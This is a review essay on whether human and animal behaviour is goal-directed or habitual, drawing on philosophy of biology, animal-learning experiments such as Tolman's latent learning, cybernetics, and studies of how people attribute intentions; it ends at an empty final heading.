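# Is human behaviour goal-directed? Goals, habits and self-organisation in the explanation of action

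## What does it mean to call behaviour goal-directed?

In the broadest sense, behaviour is goal-directed when an outcome explains it. A woman drives to a shop to buy bread, and a salmon swims upriver to reach the stream where it hatched. People routinely explain one another's actions this way, and such explanations are also common in psychology and the philosophy of action. Critics think they are overused. They argue that much of what people do is habit, or a pattern that the body and its surroundings produce without a plan, and that observers often attribute the goal afterwards. The dispute is hard to settle partly because "goal-directed" has at least four meanings, and evidence for one can be poor evidence for another.

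A driver sets out on Saturday for a shop across town. At a junction she knows well, she takes the turn to her office, as she does every weekday, and notices only when she sees the car park. This stock example appears in Discover's *Are There Purposeless Behaviors?* as a habit that serves no purpose, and in *Conflicted between Goal-Directed and Habitual Control, an fMRI Investigation* with a forgotten stop at the dry cleaner's in place of the shop. Psychologists call such mistakes slips or capture errors. *Rule reactivation and capture errors in goal directed behaviour* defines them as cases where a more salient or practised action replaces the similar, less salient one the person intended.

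Someone who calls the driver's turn goal-directed could be making any of these claims:

| Claim | Test |
|---|---|
| The turn has a function. | Look at its history: did getting to work keep the turn going? |
| Feedback corrects her driving towards an end state. | Start her somewhere else, or close a road: does she still end up in the same place? |
| A represented outcome selects the turn. | Does the turn depend on what she thinks it leads to, and on whether she wants that now? |
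| She is following an explicit goal, one she is aware of and can state. | Ask her. |

### Function and feedback

A function is an effect that explains why a behaviour was selected or kept, whether or not anyone represents that effect. Getting to work is a function of the turn because taking it got her there on past mornings, and that success strengthened the behaviour. The turn still has that function on Saturday, whatever she wants that day, because the function depends on what happened on those earlier mornings. Natural selection gives behaviour functions in a similar way over generations. Almost anything a person does regularly is therefore likely to have a function.

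Correction by feedback concerns how a system behaves now. *Goal Attributions in Biology* (Okasha, 2022) examines the philosopher Ernest Nagel's account, which identifies goal-directed behaviour by two features, plasticity and persistence. Plasticity means that the system reaches the same end from different starting points and by different paths. Persistence means that internal adjustments bring the system back when something pushes it off course. Nagel's example is the regulation of water in human blood, which keeps the water content at about 90%. Part of the account's appeal was that it does not require a mind. But a marble released anywhere inside a bowl also comes to rest at the bottom, and it has no goal. Nagel added a condition to exclude the marble, but Okasha finds it obscure and doubts that any purely behavioural definition has succeeded. Behaviour alone also does not determine what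 the end state is. For example, a salmon may be swimming towards a home stream that has dried up.

Function and end state can differ even in one simple movement. Freshwater plankton change their depth over the day, and the philosopher Larry Wright argued that experiments with artificial light show they are keeping the light intensity around them steady. But the movement evolved because of a benefit that goes along with light. Wright thought this benefit was a constant oxygen supply, while Okasha thinks avoiding predators is more likely.

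*Foundations of human spatial problem solving* separates rules from goals by what counts as an error. Under a rule that links a cue to a response, the error is a wrong response to the cue, wherever one ends up. Under a goal, the error is the wrong final state. The driver's Saturday turn is correct by her weekday rule, "left at this junction", but a mistake as a step towards the shop. When she notices and turns the car round, that correction is evidence of a goal, which the turn alone is not. Feedback can also operate at one scale and not another. All the way to the office, she makes small steering movements to keep the car in its lane, so feedback corrects her position on the road but not her route.

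### Dickinson's two criteria

Psychologists of animal learning use the term more strictly. *Goal-Directed and Habitual Processes*, a set of teaching notes, quotes the definition of Anthony Dickinson, who did much to shape the field. On his definition, an action is goal-directed when a representation of the causal relation between the action and its outcome interacts with a representation of the outcome's current value to produce the action. The interaction must happen "in a way that rationalizes the action as instrumental for attaining the goal". This is close to the everyday belief-desire model, in which people act because they want something and believe the action will bring it about. A decision theorist would replace belief with subjective probability and desire with preference.

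To meet the desire criterion, an action must change when its outcome gains or loses value. If researchers make a food unwanted, a rat that was pressing a lever for that food should press less. To meet the belief criterion, this change must depend on the animal's knowledge that the action causes the outcome. *Actions and Habits* (2018) states this as a requirement that the contingency between action and outcome mediate the effect of revaluation. Without the belief criterion, a rat's pressing could count as goal-directed even if the rat did not know that pressing produces anything. The rat might press less simply because the lever, long paired with a food that now sickens it, has become unpleasant to approach.

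Failing the tests is less informative than passing them. If switching a rat from hunger to thirst does not change how hard it works for sugar solution, the rat may still be acting on a desire, as Heyes and Dickinson (1995) explain in *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away*. The switch changes what rats do only if they have previously consumed the sugar solution and the food pellets while thirsty. Until then, they have had no chance to learn what either is worth to a thirsty animal.

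Okasha makes the opposite objection, that the belief criterion demands too much. An animal could act from belief-like and desire-like states without being able to learn which action currently causes which reward. He would count behaviour as goal-directed when it is so flexible and complex that no explanation without such states is feasible, and he admits that this criterion is vaguer. The vagueness is a problem because what seems feasible depends on how inventive the researcher is. Dickinson's criterion at least lets an experimenter find out that a given action is not goal-directed.

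The driver knows where the turn leads and does not want to be there, so the turn seems to fail the desire criterion. But one slip cannot establish this, because the sight of the junction may have revived her weekday goal for a few seconds. In that case a represented outcome did select the turn, but it was the wrong outcome for a Saturday. *Rule reactivation and capture errors* gives an example that fits this explanation, in which someone sits down to pay the bills online, starts answering email instead, and "another goal takes charge". To separate the two explanations, a researcher would have to control what the person wants at the moment of acting.

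### What people can report

If asked where she is going, the driver at the junction will name the shop. She therefore has an explicit goal, but it did not determine which way she turned. Self-report is the obvious test for explicit goals, but it is unreliable for anything else.

*Two Kinds of Purposive Action* (Butterfill, 2001) describes people who start running when they see the last bus about to leave. They know what they want, but they may not know whether they ran to reach the doors in time or in the hope that the driver would see them and wait. In another example, Ayesha kisses Tom to console him but cannot at first say why a kiss should console anybody, and she has to work it out as she would for someone else's action. Butterfill concludes that some actions happen because they are in fact reasonable and others because the agent takes them to be reasonable. The narrower lesson for testing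 goals is that a person can report the outcome correctly but leave out the belief that connects the act with it, or put that belief together only afterwards.

Theories of goals differ in whose view they describe. *GOALIATH*, a theory of goal-directed behaviour, adopts a distinction from the psychologists Austin and Vancouver, who define goals as "internal representations of desired states". Researchers can study those representations whether or not the person is aware of them, how the person experiences striving, or how an onlooker interprets the person's behaviour. Interviews mainly provide evidence about how the person experiences striving.

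### Where goal talk comes from

According to Okasha, biologists attribute goals in three different contexts, and much confusion comes from moving between them without noticing. The first is the mid-twentieth-century debate, to which Nagel contributed, about the apparent purposiveness of living things in general, as when a tadpole develops into a frog, a body holds its temperature or a bird migrates. The second is the dispute in cognitive ethology, the study of animal minds, over whether animals act from mental representations of a goal, for example when scrub jays put off hiding food while other birds are watching. The third is evolutionary biologists' practice of describing an organism as if it were a rational agent, for example by saying that a female rat kills malformed pups because she does not want to waste resources on them.

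Definitions of goal-directed behaviour differ widely. Nagel's contemporaries would have classed an insect flying towards a light as goal-directed, but ethologists use it as the standard example of behaviour that is not.

Okasha reaches a different verdict in each context. He doubts that the processes in the mid-century debate share anything beyond the reaction they provoke in human observers, unless an inner representation of the end state helps to produce all of them. In ethology, he thinks that calling some animals goal-directed is probably literally true. In evolutionary biology, he thinks the attribution is not literally true but defends it as useful. Discussions of human behaviour can just as easily confuse these contexts. For example, the claim that a taste for sugar once helped human ancestors survive is an evolutionary one, and it gives no reason to think that someone eating cake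 has survival in mind.

In *Purposiveness of Human Behavior*, Castelfranchi (2022) argues that psychologists make a "frequent mistake" when they take any clear purposefulness in human behaviour as the sign of a conscious or unconscious intention. He would keep the word "goal" for an objective that the mind represents, and "function" for an effect that reinforces or selects the behaviour from outside. In one of his examples, treating people fairly spares a person the discomfort of guilt, and the relief may well reinforce fair treatment. It does not follow that she is fair in order to avoid guilt, since usually her goal is to be fair.

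He also describes a mechanism halfway between a goal and a bare reflex, the anticipatory classifier, which has the form

Condition → Action + Expectation.

A driver sees brake lights ahead, presses the pedal and expects the car to slow. If it does, the confirmed expectation strengthens the link between seeing the lights and pressing the pedal. Goal-driven action starts instead from the goal. The agent compares it with the world and looks for something to do only if the two don't match. Skills move between these two forms. A learner has to decide to stop at a red light, but once she is experienced she stops without deciding, until an ambulance comes up behind with its siren on and she has to decide again.

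The anticipatory classifier is the most useful part of the paper because it shows that an agent can represent an outcome without using that representation to select an action. The braking driver does this when she brakes. A goal in the strict sense is a represented future state that the agent uses to select or correct her actions, so an expectation that merely accompanies an action is not a goal. This distinction does not establish how often psychologists confuse the two, nor does it answer Castelfranchi's question of how much merely conditioned behaviour people interpret as intentional.

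### When the tests disagree

Hershberger (1986), in *An approach through the looking-glass*, tested forty hungry chicks one at a time in a runway with a familiar food cup that moved in the same direction as the chick whenever the chick moved. For twenty of them, the cup moved half as far as the chick. A chick that started at a distance *D* from the cup and walked a distance *x* towards it then had *D* − *x*/2 still to go, so it would get there if it kept walking. For the other twenty, the cup moved twice as far as the chick, so the same walk left *D* + *x* to go, and a chick could reach the food only by walking away from it. The first group did well. Heyes and Dickinson give a success rate of 30% for the second group.

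Walking towards food has a useful function and a long history of selection. In the reversed runway, however, it moves the food away, and a chick that keeps approaching does not seem to be acting on knowledge of what its approach causes. The philosopher Colin Allen and the biologist Marc Bekoff disagreed, arguing that getting food 30% of the time might be enough to sustain a belief that approaching brings food, so the chicks could be acting on a reasonable but false belief.

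Heyes and Dickinson answer with the example of a pigeon that had learned that a small visual stimulus predicted food, and pecked at the stimulus. The experimenters then arranged that any peck cancelled the food. Because the bird kept pecking, the stimulus stopped predicting food, and the pecking died away. Food then followed the stimulus again, and the pecking came back. The published record, offered as an illustration, covers 40 trials and two full cycles from one bird, and Heyes and Dickinson add that the cycle often continues indefinitely. The pattern is still awkward for Allen and Bekoff, because food that arrives when the bird does not peck ought to weaken a belief that pecking produces food, but here it restarts the pecking.

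Behaviour can also satisfy Dickinson's criteria but fail others. A first trip to a shop that opened last week may depend entirely on what the driver knows and wants, but it has no history of success. People with explicit goals often lack the persistence Nagel describes. As Okasha observes, they pursue something briefly, change their minds or give up.

### Habit and self-organised behaviour

A habit is a response that a familiar cue triggers because of past repetition, regardless of how much the person now values the outcome. The usual explanation is a stimulus-response association, a learned link from a cue to an action that contains no information about the outcome. Each reward strengthens the link until the cue alone is enough to produce the action. The action therefore depends on what the person found rewarding in the past, not on her present desires and beliefs.

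Wood, Mazar and Neal (2021) point out that how habits and goals divide control of action depends partly on how one defines habit. They report that most modern accounts define it as behaviour cued directly by the context. Their example is a professor who walks to the door he has used for years, though he knows builders have closed it, and then changes course for an open one. *Actions and Habits* instead treats any behaviour that does not meet both the belief and desire criteria as habitual. A newly thirsty rat that has never tasted sugar solution while thirsty fails the desire criterion, so its behaviour is habitual by this definition, even though it may not be controlled by a cue. *Hierarchical Action Control* warns that demonstrating a habit is not straightforward, because the evidence is usually that some manipulation had no effect, and a manipulation can also have no effect because it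 is too weak.

"Habitual" does not mean the same as "automatic" either. *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* rejects treating them as equivalent and suggests looking at what an action varies with. If Tom drinks his after-work beer to get drunk, any drink of similar strength will do. If the beer is a habit, the time and place should predict his drinking it better than the effect he wants.

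Self-organised behaviour is ordered behaviour that arises from the interaction of body, brain and surroundings, without a plan that specifies the order. Unlike habit, it need not come from repetition. *Portia*, a hunting spider, makes long detours round obstacles, loses sight of its prey on the way, and seems to survey the ground before setting off. On the account that Okasha takes from Louise Barrett, the spider does not plan. At each moment it moves according to whether there are horizontal lines in its field of view, and on that terrain, following this rule takes it along the most direct route to the prey. The spider shows Nagel's plasticity, because it reaches the same end from different starts and around obstacles, yet it has no representation of the route.

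### What "usefully described" adds

Predicting behaviour well in ordinary circumstances is weak evidence about the mechanism that produces it. "She wants to get to work and knows the way" and "this junction triggers a left turn" describe different mechanisms, but both predict every turn the driver makes from Monday to Friday. Heyes and Dickinson argue more generally that where evolution has fitted an animal to its environment, behaviour that involves no beliefs or desires will look rational in natural conditions. In their view, only an unusual arrangement, such as a food cup that moves away from the animal, will expose the difference.

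The philosopher Daniel Dennett has long defended treating a system as a rational agent wherever doing so predicts its behaviour well. In *Goals, No-Goals and Own Goals* (1989), a debate between scientists and philosophers, however, the ethologist David McFarland questions whether the study of animal behaviour needs the concept of a goal at all. The philosopher Alan Montefiore replies that nobody can explain the meaningful use of language without it. According to Okasha, McFarland went further and held that natural selection has led people to believe falsely that their own actions are goal-directed.

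Okasha's defence of agent talk in evolutionary biology is more helpful than either extreme because Okasha specifies when such talk will fail. Describing an organism as pursuing a goal captures something real as long as its traits work towards a single end. An ant infected with a certain liver fluke climbs a blade of grass every evening and clamps itself to the tip, where a sheep may eat it, which the parasite needs. The rest of the ant's behaviour still benefits the ant, so a biologist who treats the ant as one agent with one goal will misread its behaviour.

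How useful a description is also depends on what it is used for. A researcher who says that *Portia* wants its prey and has worked out a way round can predict roughly where the spider will arrive, but may then look for a plan that, if Barrett is right, does not exist. Either description of the driver is good enough for guessing where she will be at nine on Tuesday, but the two suggest different ways to help her reach the shop next Saturday. If she loses track of her goal, a note on the dashboard may be enough. If the junction itself triggers the turn, she would do better to take a road that avoids it.

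## How did goals come to dominate psychological explanation?

Psychologists have changed their minds about goals at least twice. Early theorists took goals for granted, many of their successors gave them up while behaviourism dominated American psychology, and goals became central again from about 1960. The criticism that psychology overestimates goals may therefore be right about one period or branch of the field and wrong about another.

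### From Lotze to Lewin

Hermann Lotze, Emil Harless and William James asked how wanting something makes a limb move. *GOALIATH* describes their answer, which psychologists call ideomotor theory. People continually register the sensory effects of their movements and link each effect with the movement that produced it. A baby who repeatedly waves a rattle comes to associate the noise with the movement. She can then produce the movement by thinking of the noise, so the remembered noise can serve as a goal. Narziss Ach and Kurt Lewin, who studied the will, also gave goals a large role, but they were more interested in how strongly a goal drives a person than in how it produces movement.

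None of this required anyone to play down habit. James wrote in 1890 that habit "covers a very large part of life" and called it the flywheel of society. He also thought that picturing a movement tends to start it. Habit researchers now use that principle to explain how a familiar cue prompts a practised response. The cue brings the response to mind, which makes the person likely to carry it out.

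### Behaviour without purpose

The behaviourists tried to explain far more with habit than James had. Edward Thorndike (1911) argued that reward and repetition attach a response to the situation in which the animal made it. B. F. Skinner (1938) looked to the rewards available in the environment, and Clark Hull (1943) built a formal theory in which past conditioning determines the strength of a habit. These approaches appealed partly because scientists can observe movements and the events around them but not goals, and a cautious scientist assumes as little as possible beyond what she can observe. Thorndike openly ridiculed theories of goal-driven action, and *GOALIATH* even says that the stimulus-response approaches "actively suppressed" them.

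Edward Tolman, a prominent learning theorist of the period, shared the behaviourists' insistence on objective methods and, like them, worked with rats, but he still explained behaviour in terms of purpose. He held that once an animal has learned that a behaviour leads to some result, it behaves that way in order to get the result. People sometimes call his theory "purposive behaviorism" (Ormrod, 2008, *Studying Cognitive Phenomena with Behaviorist Techniques*).

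### Rats that learned without food

Tolman and the stimulus-response theorists agreed that, with practice, rats in a maze make fewer wrong turns and reach the food sooner, but they disagreed about why. *Goals and Habits in the Brain* (Dolan and Dayan, 2013) describes both explanations. Stimulus-response theorists often compared the learner to a telephone switchboard, in which experience strengthens the connections between incoming signals and outgoing responses. Tolman thought the rat forms a map of the maze and uses it to find its way.

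In 1930 Tolman and C. H. Honzik ran three groups of hungry rats through a difficult maze, one trial a day, and counted their wrong turns.

| Group | Food in the goal box | Prediction if learning requires reward | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Every day | Steady improvement | Steady improvement |
| 2 | Never | No improvement | Some improvement |
| 3 | From day 11 | No improvement until day 11, then a slow start like group 1's first days | Some improvement at first, then level with group 1 on day 12 |

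The third group caught up with the always-rewarded rats after one rewarded trial. Macmillan's *Latent learning of a maze*, a textbook figure based on the original data, shows the two groups level the next day, and Ormrod adds that the third group went on to do better. If each reward adds a little strength to the link between a junction and a turn, these rats should have learned almost nothing in ten unrewarded days and needed many rewarded trials to catch up. Tolman concluded that they had been learning the maze all along but had no reason to show it. Psychologists call this latent learning. In Tolman's terms, the food affected the rats' performance, not their learning.

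A stimulus-response theorist could still reply that the rats without food improved a little, so perhaps something else rewarded them, such as getting out of the maze. Hull's theory also contained a variable for incentive alongside habit strength, so the arrival of food might have energised existing links. But a theorist who argues this way is separating what an animal has learned from what currently moves it to act, which was a large part of what Tolman wanted.

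Two further experiments are harder to explain in this way. In the first, which Ormrod takes from Tolman's 1932 book, one group of rats ran a maze for bran mash, a favourite food, and a control group ran it for sunflower seeds. On the tenth day the experimenter gave the first group sunflower seeds too. Although both groups were now getting the same reward, these rats became slower than the controls, which suggests that they had expected the mash.

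In the second, Tolman, Ritchie and Kalish (1946) blocked the alley that had led to food and offered rats 18 others. Rats that had only learned a response should have preferred the alleys next to the blocked one, since those looked and felt most like it, but few rats chose them. Their most common choice by far was an alley that seemed to offer a short cut towards the place where they had found food.

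Even so, maze experiments cannot settle whether a rat acts on a belief about what its action will bring about. Dolan and Dayan point out that rats may find their way using special mechanisms for geometry, or simply by approaching places they associate with food. Later researchers therefore moved from mazes to levers, and to tests of the belief and desire criteria. Neither side seems to have been entirely right. Dolan and Dayan report that rats at a choice point often hesitate and look back and forth, and that those that do this more learn better. The hesitation fades with training, which researchers took to mean that rats begin by searching a map and later rely on something more automatic.

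People often say that Tolman broke with behaviourism and opened the way for cognitive psychology. Delmore (2025), in *Re-Charting Tolman's Cognitive Maps*, argues that this reading badly distorts Tolman's best-known paper, published in 1948, by judging it against later psychology. If he is right, at least one behaviourist was already studying purpose before cognitive psychology took over.

### Purpose as feedback

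There was also an objection in principle, that a goal lies in the future and a cause cannot come after its effect. In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) thought this was the main reason teleology, the explanation of things by their purposes, had fallen into disrepute. Their way round it grew out of weapons research, in which Wiener and Bigelow had tried to build a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. According to Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the project failed, but it led Wiener to think of purposeful behaviour as produced by systems that reduce the gap between the current state and some other state.

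The stock example in the 1943 paper is a torpedo that uses signals from its target to correct its course. It steers by its present error, the difference between where it is heading and where the target is, so no future event has to cause its behaviour. A clock, by contrast, is designed for a purpose and its hands move in an orderly way, but they are not moving towards a final position.

Xiong and Proctor (2018), in *Information Processing*, describe the general form of such a system. A comparator finds the difference between the present state and a reference value, which is usually set by a higher-level system. The system acts to reduce that difference, and then the comparator measures it again.

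Feedback can also go wrong in a characteristic way. Suppose a system corrects its error in steps, and each correction is *k* times the current error. Then

new error = (1 − *k*) × old error.

If *k* is ½, the error halves at every step. If *k* is 2.5, an error of 10 cm becomes one of 15 cm on the other side, then 22.5 cm on the first side, and the swings keep growing. Rosenblueth and colleagues saw the same pattern in patients with damage to the cerebellum, at the back of the brain. Such a patient has no obvious trouble at rest, but when he lifts a glass of water to his mouth, his hand swings further and further from side to side until the water spills. They suggested that the cerebellum's main function is to control feedback in purposeful movement. The concept of feedback thus gave them a specific hypothesis about a disorder, as well as making it respectable again to talk about purpose.

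The paper is less clear about what purpose is. It defines purposeful behaviour as behaviour that "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal", which its three authors concede is vague. They state that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require negative feedback, but they also recognise purposeful behaviour without it, such as a snake's strike, which is too fast for the snake to correct. They are bolder about voluntary action, calling it a physiological fact that someone who decides to drink selects a purpose and not a set of muscle contractions.

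A few years later Taylor remarked, in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, that the paper's suggestions seemed to have taken on a significance nobody could fully see when it came out. They had made correction by feedback respectable, but a torpedo can use feedback to home in on a ship without representing the outcome of hitting it. It was still an open question whether people and rats represent the outcomes they pursue.

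### Test, operate, test, exit

Tolman's critics had meanwhile found a gap in his theory. *Images and Plans*, the opening chapter of a book that did much to bring goals back into psychology, quotes the psychologist Edwin Guthrie's complaint that Tolman leaves the rat "buried in thought". Even a perfect map of the maze doesn't explain why the rat moves. The chapter accepts this criticism. Cognitive theorists had shown that stimulus-response theories were too simple, but had then assumed that an animal that knows where the food is will obviously go and get it.

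The book was Miller, Galanter and Pribram (1960), in *Plans and the Structure of Behavior*.

 Their answer to Guthrie was a small feedback loop, which they proposed as the basic unit of behaviour in place of the reflex arc. It has four steps:

1. **Test.** Compare the present state with the wanted one.
2. **Operate.** If the two differ, do something to change the present state.
3. **Test.** Compare them again, and go back to operating if they still differ.
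4. **Exit.** When they match, stop, and let the next activity begin.

*Images and Plans* describes someone who decides, while brushing her teeth, to answer a pile of letters after lunch. In the loop, she first tests whether any letter is unanswered. If one is, she answers it and checks the pile again, and she stops when the pile is empty. Answering a letter contains smaller loops. If the envelope has no stamp, she looks until she finds one, and if the envelope has a stamp, she skips that step. She did not have to think about stamps that morning. She only had to name the activity, because she could work out the details as they came up.

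A reflex ends once a stimulus has produced a response, but in the loop the result of the response determines whether the person continues. *A Prefrontal-Hippocampal Comparator for Goal-Directed Behavior* identifies the test with a comparator and quotes the model's purpose, which was to fill the "theoretical vacuum between cognition and action".

The loop fills only part of the gap. A mismatch explains why the woman starts on her letters and a match explains why she stops, but the loop does not explain why she tests for unanswered letters rather than unwashed dishes, or how she finds an operation that will reduce the mismatch. *GOALIATH* similarly criticises later computational models, which commonly treat goals as instructions or switches that somehow "know" when to activate the right routine. Ideomotor theory did try to explain how the thought of an effect leads to a movement, but Miller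 and colleagues shared the behaviourists' scorn for the theory, which was mocked for merely putting a hyphen between "ideo" and "motor".

Thorndike had proposed another solution. According to *Hierarchical Action Control*, he held that a stimulus first prompts a response, and the animal then thinks of the consequences, which either encourages the response or holds it back. Thought does not have to start the action because the stimulus has already done so.

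The loop also fits some actions better than others. *A biopsychosocial model based on negative feedback and control* contrasts the loop's separate steps with William Powers's theory, in which feedback at the lower levels is continuous. A driver keeping her car in its lane, for example, adjusts the wheel all the time, without separate tests. Powers reserved "if … then" sequences for the ninth of his eleven levels of control. The anthropologist Lucy Suchman later raised the more basic objection that plans do not determine action in any strong sense.

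### Is a goal only another name for the behaviour?

Behaviour analysts, who work in Skinner's tradition, did not accept the return of goals. Skinner's example is someone searching for her glasses. If she says "I am looking for my glasses", she seems to explain what she is doing by a future event. Skinner thought this was short for a longer statement. She might say that she has lost her glasses and will stop when she finds them, or that she has found them in the past by doing this. William Baum took the argument further. He argued that walking to the city centre and walking to the beach are different activities, and that the destination partly defines each one, so it cannot also cause the walking.

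In *On Having a Goal*, Ramnerö and Törneke (2014) also object to the usual cognitive definition of a goal as a representation of something in the future. They ask what such a goal could represent, since the future does not exist yet and has no properties to copy. *GOALIATH* defends a cognitive theory but accepts part of the criticism. It agrees that researchers often see behaviour that makes sense in light of a goal, conclude that the goal must exist inside the person, and then use it to explain the behaviour.

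The objection about the future is weaker than the one about circularity. An architect's drawing represents a house that nobody has built, but builders can follow it because the drawing exists now. Circularity is a real danger, but a researcher can avoid it by finding evidence of the goal other than the behaviour she wants to explain.

Some experiments on ideomotor theory provide evidence of this kind. *GOALIATH* reports studies in which people started an action faster when its expected effect was compatible with it, for example in position. In a brain-imaging study, participants made movements that brought up pictures of faces or houses. Before they moved, brain areas that respond to the kind of picture they were about to see were already active. The participants in these studies were evidently anticipating the effects of their actions, but, as *GOALIATH* acknowledges, the anticipation might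 have been a by-product that did nothing to produce the movement.

An animal experiment that Dolan and Dayan describe is harder to reconcile with Skinner's translation. Thirsty rats learned to press a lever, some for water and others for a sodium solution. None of them was short of salt. The experimenters then deprived both groups of salt and let them press the lever, which now delivered nothing. The rats that had earned sodium pressed more. No rat had ever relieved a need for salt by pressing, so a history of successful pressing does not explain the difference. The rats must have learned something about what the solution contained. However, the result does not meet the belief criterion, because the rats might simply have been attracted to a lever they associated with salt.

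Ramnerö and Törneke acknowledge several difficulties for behaviour analysis, their own approach. People work for world peace, which nobody has experienced and which therefore cannot have rewarded anyone. They say they are walking into town and then stay at home. They can also reach the same place by several routes, so it is awkward to treat the destination as part of one particular activity. One behaviour-analytic proposal treats a stated goal as a cue that has reliably accompanied rewarded responses. But a random word could also be such a cue, and Ramnerö and Törneke doubt that many people would call the resulting behaviour goal-directed. Their own solution is that language lets people respond to an outcome they have never experienced, because they have learned how the words describing it relate to things they have experienced. This is a serious alternative to an inner picture of the future.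 It also gives something very like a goal a real part in explaining what people do, which is more than Skinner allowed when he treated talk of goals as an abbreviation.

### Who overestimated goals?

Wendy Wood, a psychologist who studies habit, has explained why her colleagues in social and personality psychology came to neglect it. Miller and colleagues set out to replace stimulus-response explanations, which they mocked as "nickel-in-the-slot", and in 1963 Donald Campbell included habits, along with much else, in a broad concept of attitude. The idea that people act with a purpose suited social psychologists, whose field had grown partly out of Gestalt psychology, which emphasised how people perceive a situation and what it means to them. Wood also blames their methods. Social psychologists prefer experiments that change something and measure the immediate effect, often in a single session.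 An experimenter can give a participant a new goal within a minute, but a habit takes many repetitions to form.

The last point is the most persuasive because it would apply even to researchers with no theoretical objection to habit. Wood's other evidence is more indirect. Few social psychology textbooks list habit in the index. In Google's collection of digitised books, "habit" was common until the middle of the twentieth century, declined as "goal" became more common, and began to recover from about 2000. These counts cover books on every subject, including football, so they are weak evidence of what psychologists believed. A field can also neglect habit simply by studying something else, without seeing goals where there are none.

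Some social psychologists still used habit to explain behaviour. Harry Triandis argued in 1977 that as people repeat an action in the same context, it comes to depend more on habit and less on intention. Bas Verplanken, Henk Aarts and colleagues showed in the 1990s that people with strong habits deliberate less and look for less information before acting. Outside social psychology, neuroscientists and researchers on reinforcement learning never stopped studying habits.

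Elsewhere the bias was against goals. For much of the first half of the twentieth century, the leading theories of learning had no place for goals as causes, and so they had trouble explaining latent learning. The bias continued after 1960. Frith (2008), in *Social cognition*, writes that psychologists have traditionally started from a signal in the world and followed it through perception and decision to a movement, and he describes starting from the person's goals as a more recent development. Yin, in *Restoring Purpose in Behavior*, goes further, arguing that the dominant approach still assumes that earlier events cause behaviour and that goals cannot. He wants researchers to treat organisms as collections of feedback systems, so he has an interest in describing the opposing view as dominant. But Frith's milder account supports the same conclusion, and it concerns cognitive psychology,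 the field that is supposed to have brought goals back.

"Overestimation" therefore fits social and personality psychology after 1960 best, and even there, the evidence that psychologists neglected habit is clearer than the evidence that they made mistaken claims about goals. Part of the trouble is that researchers seldom said what they meant by "goal". Ramnerö and Törneke cite a review by Andrew Elliot and James Fryer, who found no agreed definition in the literature and complained that psychologists took the word's meaning for granted. A psychologist who explains an action by a goal without defining the term has not said what evidence would show that the person had no goal.

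## Do people see goals in behaviour that has none?

People readily attribute goals to one another, and sometimes to things that cannot have any. If psychologists are too ready to explain behaviour by goals, they may be showing the same tendency. It is harder to show that these attributions are wrong than that people make them, because the experimenter has to know that the behaviour had no goal, and few of the best-known experiments meet that requirement.

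### Shapes that fight and chase

For *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior* (1944), Heider and Simmel made a film of about two and a half minutes in which a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc move in and around a rectangle with a side that opens like a door. They asked 34 students to write down what happened. All but one described the shapes as living things, usually people, and 19 told a connected story. In a typical story, two men fight over a woman and she hides in a room. The exception described the film almost entirely as geometry, but she also wrote that the large triangle broke through the walls after "finding no opening".

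A second group of 36, told to treat the shapes as people, largely agreed about them. Thirty-three thought the disc went into the house to get away from the fight or protect itself, and 35 called the large triangle aggressive, mean or something similar. A third group of 44 watched the film backwards. All but two still saw human actions, although their questions had asked what kind of person each shape was. Their stories varied far more. One student saw a prisoner escaping execution, and another saw a couple arguing over their child.

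Although the cardboard shapes had no goals, the students who saw the film forwards were mostly recovering a story that its makers had put into it. Heider and Simmel had moved the shapes by hand between exposures, and their own list of scenes includes a fight and two chases, so the film is not a clear case of people seeing goals that are not there. There is also no reason to think the students believed that a triangle wanted something. Heider and Simmel wanted to know which features of the movement produced the interpretations, not whether the interpretations were correct. They suggested, for example, that the small triangle and the disc seem to be allies because they often move together. According to *Attributing Social Meaning to Animated Shapes*, many researchers were still using the original film 75 years later, so much of the later work depends on one set of movements.

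Infants also seem to interpret moving shapes in this way. The psychologists György Gergely, Gergely Csibra and colleagues (1995) repeatedly showed one-year-olds a small circle jumping over a barrier to reach a larger circle. They then took the barrier away. The infants looked longer when the small circle made the same jump as before than when it went straight across, so they evidently did not expect it to keep jumping out of habit. Infants who had watched the same jump with nothing in the way showed no such difference. Gergely and Csibra concluded that infants expect a thing with a goal to take the most efficient route available to it. This is close to what Nagel called plasticity, and an infant could expect it without supposing that the circle has thoughts.

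### On purpose or by accident

Rosset proposed in *It's no accident* (2008) that people take every action to be intentional by default and have to think further to see it as an accident. She gave participants sentences such as "She broke the vase" and asked whether people generally do such things on purpose or by accident. Half the participants had 2.4 seconds per question and half had 5 seconds. *Judging the intentionality of ambiguous action* (Eisenkoeck, 2019) reports that for ambiguous actions that are usually accidental, the hurried group answered "on purpose" 22% of the time and the other group 15%. In another of Rosset's studies, people who judged whether actions were intentional later remembered more of the unintentional ones than people who had judged whether the actions were pleasant. She took this as a sign that recognising an accident takes more thought.

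Other researchers have had mixed results. Hughes, Sandry and Trafimow (2012), in *Intentional inferences are not more likely than unintentional ones*, found that time pressure did not make participants more likely to judge ambiguous actions intentional. Their participants also responded faster and more consistently to unintentional actions, the reverse of what Rosset's theory predicts. Eisenkoeck points out that their sample was smaller than Rosset's, and that an effect did appear when they combined the usually accidental sentences with the usually intentional ones. Her own replication found that time pressure increased "on purpose" judgements, but her tests of the theory's other predictions did not support it. Even in Rosset's original study, hurried participants called the usually accidental actions accidents almost four times out of five, so the bias, if it exists, is small.

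An experiment by Moore and Pope (2014), which Eisenkoeck also describes, comes closer to meeting the requirement that the behaviour have no goal. Participants watched videos of a finger strapped to a key and judged whether the person had pressed the key or a hidden pulley had pulled the finger down. The pulley moved the finger every time, but participants judged 64% of the movements intentional. These judgements were wrong, but the case was uncertain, since participants had been told that either could happen and the video gave them little to go on. Erring in this direction might even be sensible. Some theorists argue that evolution would favour people who see too many agents, because mistaking a stone for a hungry animal does less harm than the reverse.

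These experiments have a more serious limitation as evidence about goals and habits, because observers must choose between "on purpose" and "by accident" and cannot answer "out of habit". When the driver turns towards her office on a Monday, nobody would call the turn an accident, so an observer would have to say that she did it on purpose, even if they believed that she turned out of habit.

### Do observers allow for habit?

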